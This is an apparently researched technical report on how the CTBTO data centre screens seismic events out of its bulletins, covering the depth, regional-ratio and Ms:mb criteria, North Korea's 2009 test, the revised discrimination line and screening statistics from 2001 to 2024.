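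Some natural events sound like bombs. When lava from Kīlauea in Hawaii poured into the sea in 2018, it set off thousands of small explosions, each lasting at most a few seconds and containing frequencies up to at least 100 Hz. Air-gun surveys for oil and gas also produce short, sharp sounds. If events like these reached the REB, they would probably fail the criterion and stay in the SSEB. It is difficult to test whether the criterion could remove a real explosion because few underwater explosions have a known size, place and depth, although naval trials off Florida have provided some.

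### The ratio that the centre calculates but does not use

Stations within about 2,000 km of an event record waves that are not usable at greater distances. Pn is a P-wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle, the layer under the crust, and Sn is the corresponding S-wave. Lg consists of S-waves trapped in the crust. An explosion produces proportionally more P-waves than an earthquake, so its ratio of Pn to Sn or Lg should be higher. The difference is clearest at high frequencies.

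The regional ratio could help with events that the other criteria cannot screen. Fisk, Bottone and McCartor found in *Regional Seismic Event Characterization Using a Bayesian Kriging Approach* that the depth and Ms:mb criteria together screened out fewer than half of the presumed earthquakes above mb 3.5. About 70 per cent of the events with usable regional data were fairly shallow and had no Ms. For many of these, the regional ratio was the only test available.

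The ratio also depends on the path the waves take. P-waves and S-waves fade at different rates, so the same earthquake has different ratios at 500 km and 1,500 km. Old, cold crust carries S-waves well, while hot or broken crust absorbs them. The path can therefore make an earthquake look like an explosion if it weakens the S-waves, or an explosion look like an earthquake if it preserves them.

To correct for this, Fisk and colleagues first estimated how the ratio changes with distance, separately for stable regions and for tectonic ones, where the crust is actively deforming. Then they made a map for each station showing the ratio to expect from an earthquake at every point around it. Past earthquakes near a point count most towards its value, and their influence falls off over about 6 degrees, or some 670 km. Where there have been no earthquakes, the expected ratio reverts to the world average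 and its uncertainty grows. This method is called kriging, and mining geologists also use it to estimate ore between boreholes.

The score then depends on how far an event falls below the typical explosion:

λ = (y − m) / √(u² + 0.22²)

score = −λ / 2.576 − 1

Here y is the logarithm of the event's ratio minus the value on the map, m is the average of y for known explosions, u is the map's uncertainty at that point, and 0.22 is the spread among explosions. The number 2.576 sets the chance of wrongly removing an explosion at 0.5 per cent, if the assumptions hold.

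The less is known about a region, the more an event there must differ from explosions before the program removes it. Suppose an event's y is 0.70 below the explosion average. In a region with many past earthquakes, u is close to zero, λ is −3.18 and the score is +0.24, so the program removes the event. In a region with no past earthquakes, u is 0.25, λ is −2.10 and the score is −0.18, so the program keeps it.

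On the available data, the method removed about 73 per cent of 4,173 presumed earthquakes and none of 140 explosions. With distance corrections alone, a threshold that kept every explosion would have removed only about half of the earthquakes. Fisk and colleagues expected better results from combining several frequency bands and averaging over stations, although only about a quarter of the events with regional data had been recorded at more than one station.

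The perfect result for explosions is limited evidence that the method is reliable, because the team chose the 0.5 per cent level so that none of these explosions would be removed, and estimated the average and spread of explosions from the same data. Even in a test on independent data, no errors in 140 explosions would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2 per cent. The explosions also came from few places. Of the 160 that the team collected, 99 were at the Nevada Test Site, and only ten stations had recorded any of them. The maps for other regions are based on earthquakes alone, on the assumption that explosions there would differ from local earthquakes by the same average amount. Nobody can check this assumption without an explosion in the region, and a ban on testing makes new ones rare.

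According to Villagrán and colleagues, Working Group B rejected the score because it raises the chance of false positives and so could remove an explosion. Any additional criterion carries that risk, since one score above zero is enough to screen out an event. But the regional ratio could remove an explosion even when every measurement was correct, because some explosions produce unusually strong S-waves. The depth criterion could do so only if someone misjudged the depth, since no bomb has ever been exploded 10 km down. The decision leaves many small, shallow earthquakes on the list, but it seems reasonable because the bulletin is meant to err on the side of keeping events.

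The program still calculates the regional score and stores it in the centre's database. Once the treaty is in force, states that trust the calibration in a region of interest could therefore ask for the score to be included in their national screening.

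## How does comparing two magnitudes work, and why was the line moved?

The last of the three criteria that can remove an event from the SSEB compares the event's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with its body-wave magnitude (mb). An earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb, so the program removes events whose Ms is high enough relative to mb. In 2009, this rule nearly removed a North Korean nuclear test, and Working Group B has since replaced that version of the rule.

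### Why earthquakes make larger surface waves

Both magnitudes start from the height of a wave on a station's record. Bormann and Dewey (2012), in *The new IASPEI standards for determining magnitudes from digital data*, give the standard formula for surface waves as

Ms = log₁₀(A / T) + 1.66 log₁₀ Δ + 0.3

where A is the height of the ground motion in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), T is the period of the wave, between 18 and 22 seconds, and Δ is the distance in degrees. The IDC corrects for distance a little differently. By this formula, an event of Ms 3.6 moves the ground by only about 45 nanometres at a station 60 degrees, or 6,700 km, away. The formula for mb is similar but also corrects for depth. The event's magnitude is the average over all stations with a usable reading.

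An mb 5 earthquake typically breaks a patch of fault a few kilometres across in about a second. One-second waves from different parts of the patch leave slightly out of step and partly cancel. Twenty-second waves are about 70 km long, much longer than the patch, so waves from all parts of it add up. An explosion's source is smaller and quicker, so its one-second waves stay more closely in step, and it can reach the same mb with weaker twenty-second waves. *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant* (Woods, Kedar and Helmberger, 1993) describes explosions as much richer in short-period energy than earthquakes.

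The difference largely disappears for deep earthquakes, because surface-wave motion dies away with depth and a deep source excites little of it. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, note that deep earthquakes, like explosions, have a small Ms for their mb. The comparison therefore works mainly for shallow earthquakes, and the depth criterion is needed for deep ones.

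### The two lines and the score

On a graph of Ms against mb, the criterion is a straight line with earthquakes mostly above it. Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives the line that the IDC used in 2009:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

The program removed an event of at least mb 3.5 if its Ms was above the line by more than the margin of error. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote the present rule from the IDC's manual. The program now removes an event if

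mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

Here σ is the standard error of the difference between the two magnitudes. Suppose single-station readings scatter by about 0.35 around the event's average, and 45 stations measured mb and 15 measured Ms. Then σ is about 0.35 × √(1/45 + 1/15), or 0.10. Adding 1.96σ gives an upper bound on the difference, with the same 2.5 per cent chance of error as the depth rule.

The score must be above zero exactly when this inequality holds. Scaled in the same way as the regional score, it would be

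score = (0.64 − (mb − Ms)) / 1.96σ − 1

This form is an inference, but it fits the scores that Alvizuri and colleagues list for two mining events. The one in north-western Russia had an mb of 4.0, an Ms of 3.6 and a score of 0.23, which implies a σ of 0.10. That is plausible for 18 and 27 stations. If the score were simply the distance past the line, σ would have to be 0.005, far too small. The other event, at Kiruna in Sweden, had an mb of 4.7 and a score of −2.03. The slides give its Ms as 3.9 in one place and 3.0 in another. The first implies a σ of 0.08 and the second 0.53, so 3.0 is probably a misprint.

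### The 2009 test under both rules

For North Korea's test of 25 May 2009, Koch lists the IDC's magnitudes as mb 4.5, from 45 stations, and Ms 3.6, from 15. At mb 4.5, the old line is at Ms 3.43, so the test was on the earthquake side by almost 0.2. The margin of error was the only reason the program didn't screen it out. With the station scatter assumed above, that margin would have been about 0.22.

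The first test, in 2006, was no clearer. The IDC had no Ms for it, but Murphy, Kohl and colleagues (2010), in *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive Advanced Analysis*, measured 2.93 at six stations in the region. That value and the IDC's mb of 4.1 place the test almost exactly on the old line. They concluded that the comparison could not confidently identify either test as an explosion.

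Koch, who works at Germany's geological survey, looked more closely at the 15 station readings from 2009. They formed two groups, with six readings 0.2 to 0.5 above the average and seven about as far below it. All the high ones came from stations to the west and north-west, between 290 and 320 degrees on the compass. One of the low readings, from station ATTU, was not a real signal. Koch then searched other IMS stations for surface waves that the bulletin had missed and found seven he could measure, mostly in the same north-westerly direction. With these included, Ms rose to 3.74. Stations in Germany's own network gave a value about 0.1 higher.

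| Ms used, with mb 4.5 | Old rule | Present rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.60 (IDC) | 0.18 above the line; kept because of the margin | mb − Ms = 0.90; kept |
| 3.74 (more IMS stations) | 0.32 above; probably removed | 0.76; kept |
| 3.84 (German stations) | 0.42 above; probably removed | 0.66; kept |

*Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes* (Koch, 2010) concludes that the old rule would most likely have removed the test if the IDC had used the extra readings. So the test stayed in the SSEB partly because the data were incomplete. More stations would have raised Ms and narrowed the margin, and both changes would have made removal more likely.

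The present rule keeps the test in all three cases, whatever the value of σ, because the difference is above 0.64 before the program adds the margin. With the IDC's magnitudes and a σ of 0.10, the score is about −2.3. But with the German readings alone, the test would have been only 0.02 from the line, and if Ms had been above 3.86, the present rule would also have needed its margin to keep the test.

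### Why were the surface waves so large?

Murphy and colleagues showed how unusual the 2009 test was by estimating its yield from each magnitude separately. They used relations derived from earlier explosions, where W is the yield in kilotons:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ W

Ms = 2.1 + 1.0 log₁₀ W

The US Geological Survey's mb of 4.7 corresponds to a yield of 2.2 kilotons, while an Ms of 3.6 corresponds to 32 kilotons. A 2.2-kiloton explosion should have had an Ms of about 2.4, so the measured Ms was more than one unit too high.

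The explosion may have released strain stored in the rock, which would have added an earthquake-like source to the explosion's own. The effect on Ms depends on how the rock slips. Surface waves weaken in all directions if one block is pushed up over another, and strengthen if one block drops. If the blocks slide past each other horizontally, the waves grow in some directions and shrink in others, so the average across a network barely changes.

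Murphy and colleagues found evidence that the 2009 explosion released strain in the surrounding rock. Several stations recorded Love waves, surface waves that shake the ground from side to side and that a purely outward push does not produce. Nobody saw Love waves from the 2006 explosion, but if they had been present in the same proportion, they would have been just below the noise. The team then fitted the records with a combination of an explosion and other movements, and found that the released strain raised Ms by only 0.06, far too little to explain the high Ms.

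If the rock around the shot shortens vertically and spreads equally in all horizontal directions, it produces no Love waves, so this analysis could have missed the movement. Such movement strengthens the ordinary surface waves in every direction. Murphy and colleagues thought that a larger component of this movement might explain the discrepancy, but their data could not establish it. In *Explosion Source Models for Seismic Monitoring at High Frequencies*, Patton develops models in which the shock wave damages the surrounding rock and the damage itself generates seismic waves.

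Koch left open whether the waves' path was responsible instead. His high readings came from stations on the old, stable crust of Eurasia, which might carry surface waves well. That could explain the difference between his two groups of stations, but hardly an excess of a whole magnitude unit.

The size of the test might also matter, since most of the explosions used to derive the yield relations were larger. Murphy and colleagues doubted this, because the 2009 test was larger than the 2006 test and departed even further from the relations. The much larger 2017 test complicates their argument. Walter and Wen, in *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test*, give the US mb as 6.3, for which the same relations predict an Ms of about 4.6. The IDC measured an Ms of 4.9, only 0.3 higher.

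Selby (2015) wrote in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* that the physical basis of the criterion was still "not fully understood", and named yield, depth and the weakening of P-waves as possible influences. Hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs one-second P-waves but has much less effect on 20-second surface waves, so the same bomb would have a lower mb over hot mantle than over cold. The difference mb − Ms would then be smaller, making the explosion look more like an earthquake.

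The historical record may also have made the method look more reliable than it is. Many of the foreign explosions in it were Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where, as Murphy and colleagues note, strain released from the rock often reduced the surface waves. This is partly why those explosions were easy to tell from earthquakes. The same bombs would have been harder to distinguish at a site with the opposite kind of strain. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) were still investigating reports that the comparison had failed for some of the North Korean explosions.

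### A line drawn from 409 explosions

The new line came from AWE Blacknest, the seismology group of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. In 2012, Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers published an analysis of the magnitudes of 409 past underground nuclear explosions and proposed the line Ms = mb − 0.64, with a slope of 1 instead of 1.25. Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015) summarise this proposal in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*. They also measured the first three North Korean tests themselves and found all of them on the explosion side.

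*Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, by Selby, Marshall and Bower, lists sources for the magnitudes that include studies of tests in Nevada, Kazakhstan, Novaya Zemlya, China, the South Pacific, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The variety of rock at these sites is useful because local geology seems to matter so much. But the magnitudes were not all obtained in the same way. Some mb values came from the bulletin of the International Seismological Centre (ISC), which collects readings from agencies worldwide, and others from Blacknest's own calculations. Some Ms values came from a single British station. Most of the explosions took place before the IDC existed, so their magnitudes could not have come from its own procedure.

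Changing the slope matters most for small events:

| mb | Ms on the old line | Ms on the new line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.18 | 2.86 |
| 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| 5.5 | 4.68 | 4.86 |
| 6.5 | 5.93 | 5.86 |

The old and new lines cross at about mb 6.2. Below that, an event now needs a higher Ms before the program screens it out. At mb 3.5 the required Ms is almost 0.7 higher, so the surface waves must have nearly five times the amplitude required before.

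A slope of 1 makes sense for small events. As long as the source is compact, doubling its strength doubles both the one-second and the 20-second waves, so the two magnitudes rise by the same amount. In larger events the one-second waves grow less than the 20-second waves, which makes the slope steeper. The yield relations that Murphy and colleagues used imply a slope of 1.33 for explosions, so the old value of 1.25 was not unreasonable for big tests, but extending it to small ones was risky. North Korea's tests fit a slope of 1 fairly well. For these tests, mb − Ms was about 1.2 in 2006, 0.9 in 2009 and 1.2 in 2017, with no obvious trend over two units of magnitude. However, these are only a few tests at one site, and the Ms for 2006 is not the IDC's.

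Moving the line leaves more earthquakes on the list. An earthquake with an mb of 4.0 and an Ms of 3.2 is 0.4 above the old line, so the old rule would have removed it if enough stations had measured it. The present rule keeps it because mb minus Ms is 0.8, which is above 0.64. Ogden (2025), also at Blacknest, cites the 2012 paper for an estimate that the comparison screens out about 40 per cent of events. All the criteria together remove only about a third of the REB, so the 40 per cent must refer to a narrower group, probably events for which both magnitudes exist.

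### From the first test to a new rule

In 2007, Selby and Bowers presented the implications of North Korea's first test for screening. The second test made the issue harder to ignore. According to Koch, the secretariat's first public statements about it suggested that the event might have an earthquake-like signature and be hard to identify as an explosion. He wrote in 2010 that a revision of the criteria had already begun.

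Alvizuri and colleagues trace the present rule to Working Group B's report for the 34th session of the Preparatory Commission, which was probably in 2010. If so, the states' experts acted about a year after the second test and before the analysis appeared in a journal. Anderson and colleagues confirm that the large Ms values of the two tests prompted a reconsideration of screening at the IDC, which led to the recommendation of a slope of 1.

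That is fast for a body that works by consensus. Agreement may have been easier because the new line makes screening more cautious for nearly all events, so a state worried about missing a test had no reason to object.

### An error that more stations cannot reduce

Statisticians and seismologists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a different weakness, which is error that all stations share. Suppose the rock at a test site strengthens the surface waves in every direction, making each station's Ms 0.4 units too high. The average is then also 0.4 too high, however many stations contribute. But the usual standard error shrinks as stations are added, so a large network makes the wrong average look very precise.

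Anderson and colleagues therefore divided the error into two parts:

Ms − mb = μ + model error + station noise

Here μ is the average for explosions. Model error is the same for all stations that record an event and covers whatever the corrections miss, such as the effect of local rock or an inaccurate depth. Station noise differs from one station to the next, and averaging across stations reduces only this noise.

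To estimate the two parts, they used 1,906 station readings from 59 Soviet, Chinese and French explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events between 1964 and 2000. They drew 5,000 random samples from these readings and recalculated the errors each time, which let them choose cautious values. They then applied the method to the 2009 test, which was not in the data, using readings from 27 stations, and got a p-value of 0.15. About 15 per cent of explosions would therefore look at least as much like an earthquake as this one did, so there was no good reason to screen it out. With the usual standard error, the p-value was practically zero, and the method would have screened the explosion out.

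Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, presented the method to Working Group B's waveform experts in August 2012, this time with IDC data for 2008. Their formula was

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

The 1.4 means that an average explosion has an Ms 1.4 below its mb. The variance of the model error is 0.15, that of the station noise is 0.1, and n is the number of stations. The calculation for the 2009 test uses an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 instead of the IDC's values. With 27 stations, Z is 0.467 / 0.392, or 1.19, and the p-value is 0.12. If the whole variance were divided by 27, rather than just the station noise variance, Z would be 4.9 and the p-value less than one in a million.

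The calibration with IDC data began with 12,120 events, from which Anderson and Selby removed 1,772 to which the IDC had applied its current criteria. If the figure of 1.4 comes from the remaining 10,348, it mostly describes small earthquakes, since there were no known nuclear tests in 2008. The earlier calibration used 59 real explosions, so it is a better basis for describing them.

Their formula also helps explain the present rule. With very many stations, the term 0.1/n disappears. If one accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly removing an explosion, the test then removes events for which

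mb − Ms < 1.4 − 1.96 × √0.15 = 0.64

This is the line that the IDC already uses, so the gap between the average explosion, at 1.4, and the line, at 0.64, is just large enough to allow for the model error. The present rule has no separate term for that error, but the position of the line seems to provide the protection that Anderson and colleagues wanted.

With few stations, the present rule is more cautious than the Los Alamos test because it subtracts the whole margin for noise from 0.64. For the same noise, the Los Alamos test would remove an event with one Ms reading if the difference were below 0.42, while the present rule would remove it only if the difference were below about 0.02. That may be one reason the IDC had little need to adopt the new formula. The rule that Alvizuri and colleagues quoted in 2023 still has the simpler form.

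### Events without a surface-wave magnitude

Neither version can assess an event that has no Ms, which Woods and colleagues identified in 1993 as the method's main limit. At mb 3.5, the smallest size that the IDC screens, an event on the new line would move the ground by about 8 nanometres at a distance of 60 degrees. An explosion with a difference of 1.2 would move it by only 2 nanometres. Background motion can easily hide waves of that size.

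Even in 2009, when 59 stations contributed to the location, only 15 supplied an Ms. Koch examined 14 more stations, and half of them had signals too marginal to measure. Earthquakes also interfere with the measurements, because surface waves from a distant event can take many minutes to pass a station. About 12 minutes after the 2009 test, an earthquake near Japan's Ryukyu Islands sent out somewhat larger surface waves, which appear on the same records. If it had happened a little earlier, some of the readings might have been impossible.

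The IDC's software automatically assigns surface waves to events. It predicts when waves of each period should arrive and applies a set of rules if several events are possible. Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022), in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, identify three ways this can fail. In one, waves from an event more than 100 degrees away are assigned to a closer event. If the closer event were an explosion, the mistake could raise its Ms and make it look like an earthquake.

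A subtler bias affects events near the limit of detection. Suppose a small explosion's true Ms is 3.0, but stations can measure it only if their own reading is above 3.1. Stations where the waves are weak contribute no reading, so the average of the rest is too high. Seismologists can correct for this with a method known as maximum likelihood, which also takes into account the stations that detected no signal. Selby and colleagues' list of sources shows that some of the historical mb values were calculated this way.

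The lack of surface waves is slight evidence against an earthquake, since an earthquake of mb 4.5 would normally produce some, but the criterion does not use this evidence.

### The same event with a different mb

A fixed line is valid only for magnitudes measured in one particular way. Bormann and Dewey report that the US mb is on average about 0.4 higher than the IDC's, although both agencies use the same symbol. The gap grows with earthquake size and reached 1.3 for the great Sumatra earthquake of 2004.

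Kim, Granville and Richards, in *Discrepancies Among PIDC, ISC, and USGS Seismic Magnitudes*, investigated why the prototype data centre's magnitudes differed from those of other agencies. For 100 earthquakes that the US agency had rated at exactly 5.0, the prototype centre's average was 4.49. The team remeasured the same records with a classical method from the 1970s and obtained 4.65. In earlier work on larger events, they had traced most of the difference from the classical method to the filter and the time window. The centre looked for the highest wave only in the first 5.5 seconds of the signal, but the signal from a large earthquake can still be growing after that. An explosion's signal peaks almost at once, and for 13 nuclear explosions the two methods agreed quite well.

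The short window makes large earthquakes easier to screen out. It lowers mb and leaves Ms unchanged, so the difference becomes smaller and the program can remove the event more easily. But if an explosion's mb is too low, the program could remove that too. The US mb values for North Korea's tests of 2006, 2009 and 2017 were 4.3, 4.7 and 6.3, each 0.2 above the IDC's. The 409 explosions in Selby and colleagues' study have magnitudes from several other sources. If those sources also gave higher values than the IDC would have, explosions are closer to the line in practice than in the study. An offset of 0.2 would be most of the 0.26 that separated the 2009 test from the new line.

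The side of the old line on which an event fell could depend on which agency's magnitudes were used. With the IDC's mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6, the 2009 test fell on the earthquake side. With the American mb of 4.7 and the same Ms, it would have fallen on the explosion side, because the line at that mb was at an Ms of 3.68. A state that wants to apply the rule to its own magnitudes therefore has to work out a new threshold first.

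## How are the scores combined, and what have they produced since 2001?

The program doesn't add the scores together or weigh one against another. It applies a short list of conditions to each event, which Villagrán and colleagues print as a few lines of code:

| Step | Condition | Category | In the SSEB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mb is below 3.5 | Not considered | Yes |
| 2 | The program could calculate no score | Insufficient data | Yes |
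| 3 | At least one score is above zero | Screened out | No |
| 4 | At least one score exists, and none is above zero | Not screened out | Yes |

The size test comes first, so an earthquake of mb 3.4 at a depth of 500 km stays in the SSEB, even though it is plainly too deep to be a bomb. The code has no separate line for events without an mb, such as those that only infrasound stations recorded. It marks a missing score as −999, and if the database marks a missing mb the same way, these events also count as below 3.5.

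The printed code still includes the regional score, but in practice only the other three can remove an event.

### One positive score is enough

A negative score never cancels a positive one, so the program removes an event with a depth score of +0.1 and an Ms:mb score of −3. This makes sense because the criteria cover different kinds of earthquake. Deep earthquakes have weak surface waves, so if the program required two criteria to agree, it would keep many of the deep earthquakes that are easiest to rule out.

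The drawback is that every added criterion is another chance to remove an explosion by mistake. The depth and Ms:mb rules each allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error. If the hydroacoustic rule allowed the same and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.975³ = 7.3 per cent

Adding the regional score, with its design error of 0.5 per cent, would raise this to 7.8 per cent. If the errors were related, the total could differ, but it could never exceed 8 per cent, the sum of the four error rates.

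For most tests the risk should be lower, provided the margins cover the real errors. The 2.5 per cent in the depth rule applies to an explosion exactly 10 km down, and a bomb at 1 km is far from that limit. A test on land would also have no hydroacoustic score. Often it would have no depth score either, and the outcome would then depend on the Ms:mb comparison alone.

### What a reader of the SEB sees

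Each event in the SEB has a block of screening results below its location and magnitudes. IDC's message-format manual from 2000 prints a complete entry from the prototype centre, for an event in the Timor region of Indonesia on 27 January 2000. Five stations had measured its mb, 4.2, but only one had measured its Ms, 3.3. The main fields were:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Category | NS/Onsh | Not screened out; error ellipse entirely on land |
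| Score | −0.72 | Composite score |
| Dscore | blank | No depth score; the depth was fixed at 0 km |
| Mscore | −0.72 | Ms:mb score |
| Rscore | +1.26 | Regional score |
| Hscore | blank | No hydroacoustic score |
| mbms | 2.01 | 1.25 mb − Ms |
| Smbms | 0.67 | Margin of error for that difference |

The old Ms:mb line was at a difference of 2.20. This event was 0.19 past it on the earthquake side, within the margin of 0.67, so the program did not screen it out. Dividing 0.19 by 0.67 and subtracting 1 gives −0.72, which matches the printed score. An event on the line therefore scores −1, and one on the explosion side scores lower. A score between −1 and zero means the event is on the earthquake side but within the margin. Under the present rule, the Timor event would score below −1, because its mb minus Ms is 0.9, which is on the explosion side of the line at 0.64.

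The regional score of +1.26, from a single station about 920 km away, would have removed the event if it had counted. But it was not used in 2000 to calculate this entry's composite score or assign its category, although Coyne and colleagues still listed regional characteristics among the centre's screening criteria in 2012.

The format also has a field for event type, with codes ranging from "known earthquake" to "suspected nuclear explosion". The Timor entry has "uk", for unknown. Further down, the format includes measurements that are not used in the four scores, such as the complexity of the P-wave, which a state could use in its own analysis.

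Villagrán and colleagues note that the centre's secure website displays a missing score as 0 instead of −999, so users could mistake an event that the program couldn't test on depth for one that narrowly failed to meet the depth criterion.

### How the categories have changed

The centre's archive has event categories from 28 March 2001 onwards. Some later days are missing, including 16 in January and February 2005, soon after the Sumatra earthquake. By the end of 2024 the program had categorised 791,820 events. Roughly 270,000 of these were screened out, an estimate based on multiplying each year's total by the share screened out that year.

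Villagrán and colleagues use 2012 to 2024 as their benchmark, because the network was nearly complete by then and the share of events in each category had settled. Over that period the program screened out about 32 per cent of events and did not consider 35 per cent. Another 19 per cent had insufficient data, and 14 per cent were not screened out. The simple averages for all years since 2001 are about 34 per cent screened out, 31 per cent not considered, 24 per cent with insufficient data and 11 per cent not screened out.

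| Year | Events in the REB | Screened out | Not considered | Insufficient data | Not screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 23,082 | 28.6% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 8.3% |
| 2005 | 26,852 | 44.5% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 9.0% |
| 2009 | 36,308 | 35.9% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 3.9% |
| 2011 | 44,761 | 38.6% | 29.2% | 19.9% | 12.3% |
| 2012 | 37,435 | 33.9% | 34.0% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| 2021 | 38,037 | 37.4% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
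| 2024 | 34,849 | 29.9% | 37.7% | 18.0% | 14.4% |

Additional stations have provided more measurements of moderate events, which probably helps explain why the share with insufficient data has halved since 2002. But they also detect more small events, which the program doesn't test, and the number of events not considered rose from about 5,600 in 2002 to 13,100 in 2024. Partly for this reason, the SSEB has become more like the REB as the network has improved. It kept 55.5 per cent of categorised events in 2005 and 70.1 per cent in 2024.

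The share of events not screened out rose from 3.9 per cent in 2009 to 14.0 per cent in 2012. Of the events with a usable score, the program removed 90 per cent in 2009 and 71 per cent in 2012. Working Group B moved the Ms:mb line at about this time, which would have had this effect, but the move is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share with insufficient data fell by 11 points over the same three years, so the program was also scoring more events. The published shares don't separate the two causes. The share screened out had also jumped earlier, from 28.4 per cent in 2003 to 40.9 per cent in 2004, and that rise also has no published explanation.

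### The aftershocks of 2011

The REB listed about 6,700 more events in 2011 than in 2010, partly because of the Tōhoku aftershocks. The number screened out rose by about 4,100, so the SSEB grew by only 2,600. The SSEB contained 61.4 per cent of REB events in 2011, compared with 65.3 per cent in 2010.

Something similar happened in 2021, the year of a great earthquake off Alaska, when the SSEB kept 62.6 per cent. Villagrán and colleagues expect it to keep 60 to 65 per cent in such years and 65 to 70 per cent in others. However, the large earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in 2023 had no visible effect, and the SSEB kept 67.7 per cent. The difference may be because the 2011 and 2021 sequences were mostly under the sea, where the program can also use the hydroacoustic criterion. The study doesn't break the removals down by criterion, so its figures can't confirm this.

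### Small events are the hardest to test

Between 2012 and 2024, the program screened out about 45 per cent of events between mb 3.5 and 4 and about 95 per cent of those above mb 6. Most of the difference comes from missing measurements. Among the smallest events that the program tests, 38 per cent had insufficient data, compared with about 20 per cent between mb 4 and 4.5 and 2 per cent among the largest events.

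The share of events not screened out is highest between mb 4 and 4.5, where many events are large enough to score but not to exceed the margins of error. Villagrán and colleagues put the share at about 20 per cent in this range and 5 per cent for the largest events. Their yearly figures imply a slightly higher share in this range, because about 21 per cent of all events above mb 3.5 were not screened out, and the highest group can't be below the average.

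North Korea's 2017 test should be among the few events above mb 6 that remained after screening. Screening would be least informative for a much smaller explosion. One of mb 3.7, for example, would quite likely have no score.

### What the SSEB contains

With the benchmark shares, 68 of every 100 events in the REB remain in the SSEB. Of those 68, the program did not consider 35 and had insufficient data for 19. It tested the other 14, and they met no criterion:

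| Category | Share of the SSEB | Average per day in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 51% | 36 |
| Insufficient data | 28% | 17 |
| Not screened out | 21% | 14 |

About four in five entries are therefore in the SSEB because the program did not or could not test them. The 14 a day that it did test are not a list of suspected explosions, because most are probably shallow earthquakes whose surface waves were too weak, or whose measurements were too uncertain, for a positive score. Others may be volcanic events or meteorites, which Coyne and colleagues list among the possible sources in the centre's bulletins.

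Screening looks more effective if one counts only the events that the program could test, of which it removed about 70 per cent. A state that wanted to examine only the events that were tested and not removed would have to filter the SEB by category, because the SSEB mixes them with untested ones.

Events that stayed on the analysts' working list but did not qualify for the REB never received a screening category. Ali and Alamneh counted roughly 205,000 such events between 2000 and 2024.

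### Few states subscribe to the screened bulletin

National data centres and other authorised users can subscribe to bulletins, which the centre emails as soon as they are ready. Villagrán and colleagues counted 15 subscriptions to the SSEB, 31 to the SEB and 117 to the REB, the full list that the SSEB was meant to shorten.

The study suggests that users may be less interested in the SEB and SSEB. It considers screening very important for verifying the treaty, but points out that the IDC's training courses for national data centres have no lectures or exercises on how screening sorts events into categories. The study's views are not necessarily the CTBTO's. Staff who have never learned to read the scores may see little reason to subscribe, but the courses might also omit screening because few centres ask for it.

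Some states prefer their own methods. Mulwa (2024) describes how Kenya's national data centre applies several tests in sequence, using each result in the next. Such a centre needs the REB and the station data more than categories assigned by others. The message format of 2000 also let subscribers define national bulletins with their own depth limit and Ms:mb line, but the study gives no figures for those bulletins.

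The SSEB may offer too little. It contains nothing that the SEB lacks, and anyone who receives the SEB can quickly delete the screened-out events. Removing a third of the entries also saves little work for a state interested in only one region.

Subscriptions measure use imperfectly, because users can also read the bulletins on the secure website or request them individually. The study has no figures for either, and it doesn't report asking the national centres why they chose one bulletin over another.

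## What mistakes does screening make?

Screening can remove a nuclear explosion from the SSEB or leave a natural or other non-nuclear event in it. The program came close to removing North Korea's 2009 test. It leaves non-nuclear events in the bulletin every day, and nothing suggests that any of the events it tested and kept in 2024 was a nuclear test.

### Why the criteria favour one mistake over the other

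The margins of error in the depth and Ms:mb rules favour keeping an event, and a missing measurement can never remove one.

The drawback is that the list of remaining events is long. North Korea's six tests are the only known nuclear explosions among the 791,820 events that the program categorised up to the end of 2024, so the average event had about a 1 in 130,000 chance of being one. At those odds, keeping an event about which nothing else is known makes sense only if missing a test is at least 130,000 times as bad as examining one earthquake needlessly. Many governments would probably accept that ratio, but even if all six tests stayed in the SSEB, they were only six of its roughly 520,000 entries.

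Wrongly removing a test would do less damage than this reasoning assumes, because the event would still be in the REB, which has almost eight times as many subscriptions as the SSEB. The worse harm might be political, since a government accused of testing could cite the event's "screened out" category in its defence.

Suspicion of a harmless event can also do more than take up an analyst's time. On 16 August 1997, stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site, and it raised false suspicions of a Russian test. As the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* recounts, data from more stations put the event in the sea off the islands' east coast, with a small margin of error. Experts faxed each other records of the event alongside those of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the area.

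### The test on events from 1996 and 1997

The Kara Sea event was one of several that American contractors examined closely when they tested the first screening criteria at the prototype data centre. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes the test, which covered every REB event above mb 3.5 from 1996 and 1997, more than 30,000 in all. Two were underground nuclear tests at Lop Nor, the last that China has announced. The criteria were depth, Ms:mb, offshore location, and regional ratios of P-waves to S-waves, for which 50 stations supplied data.

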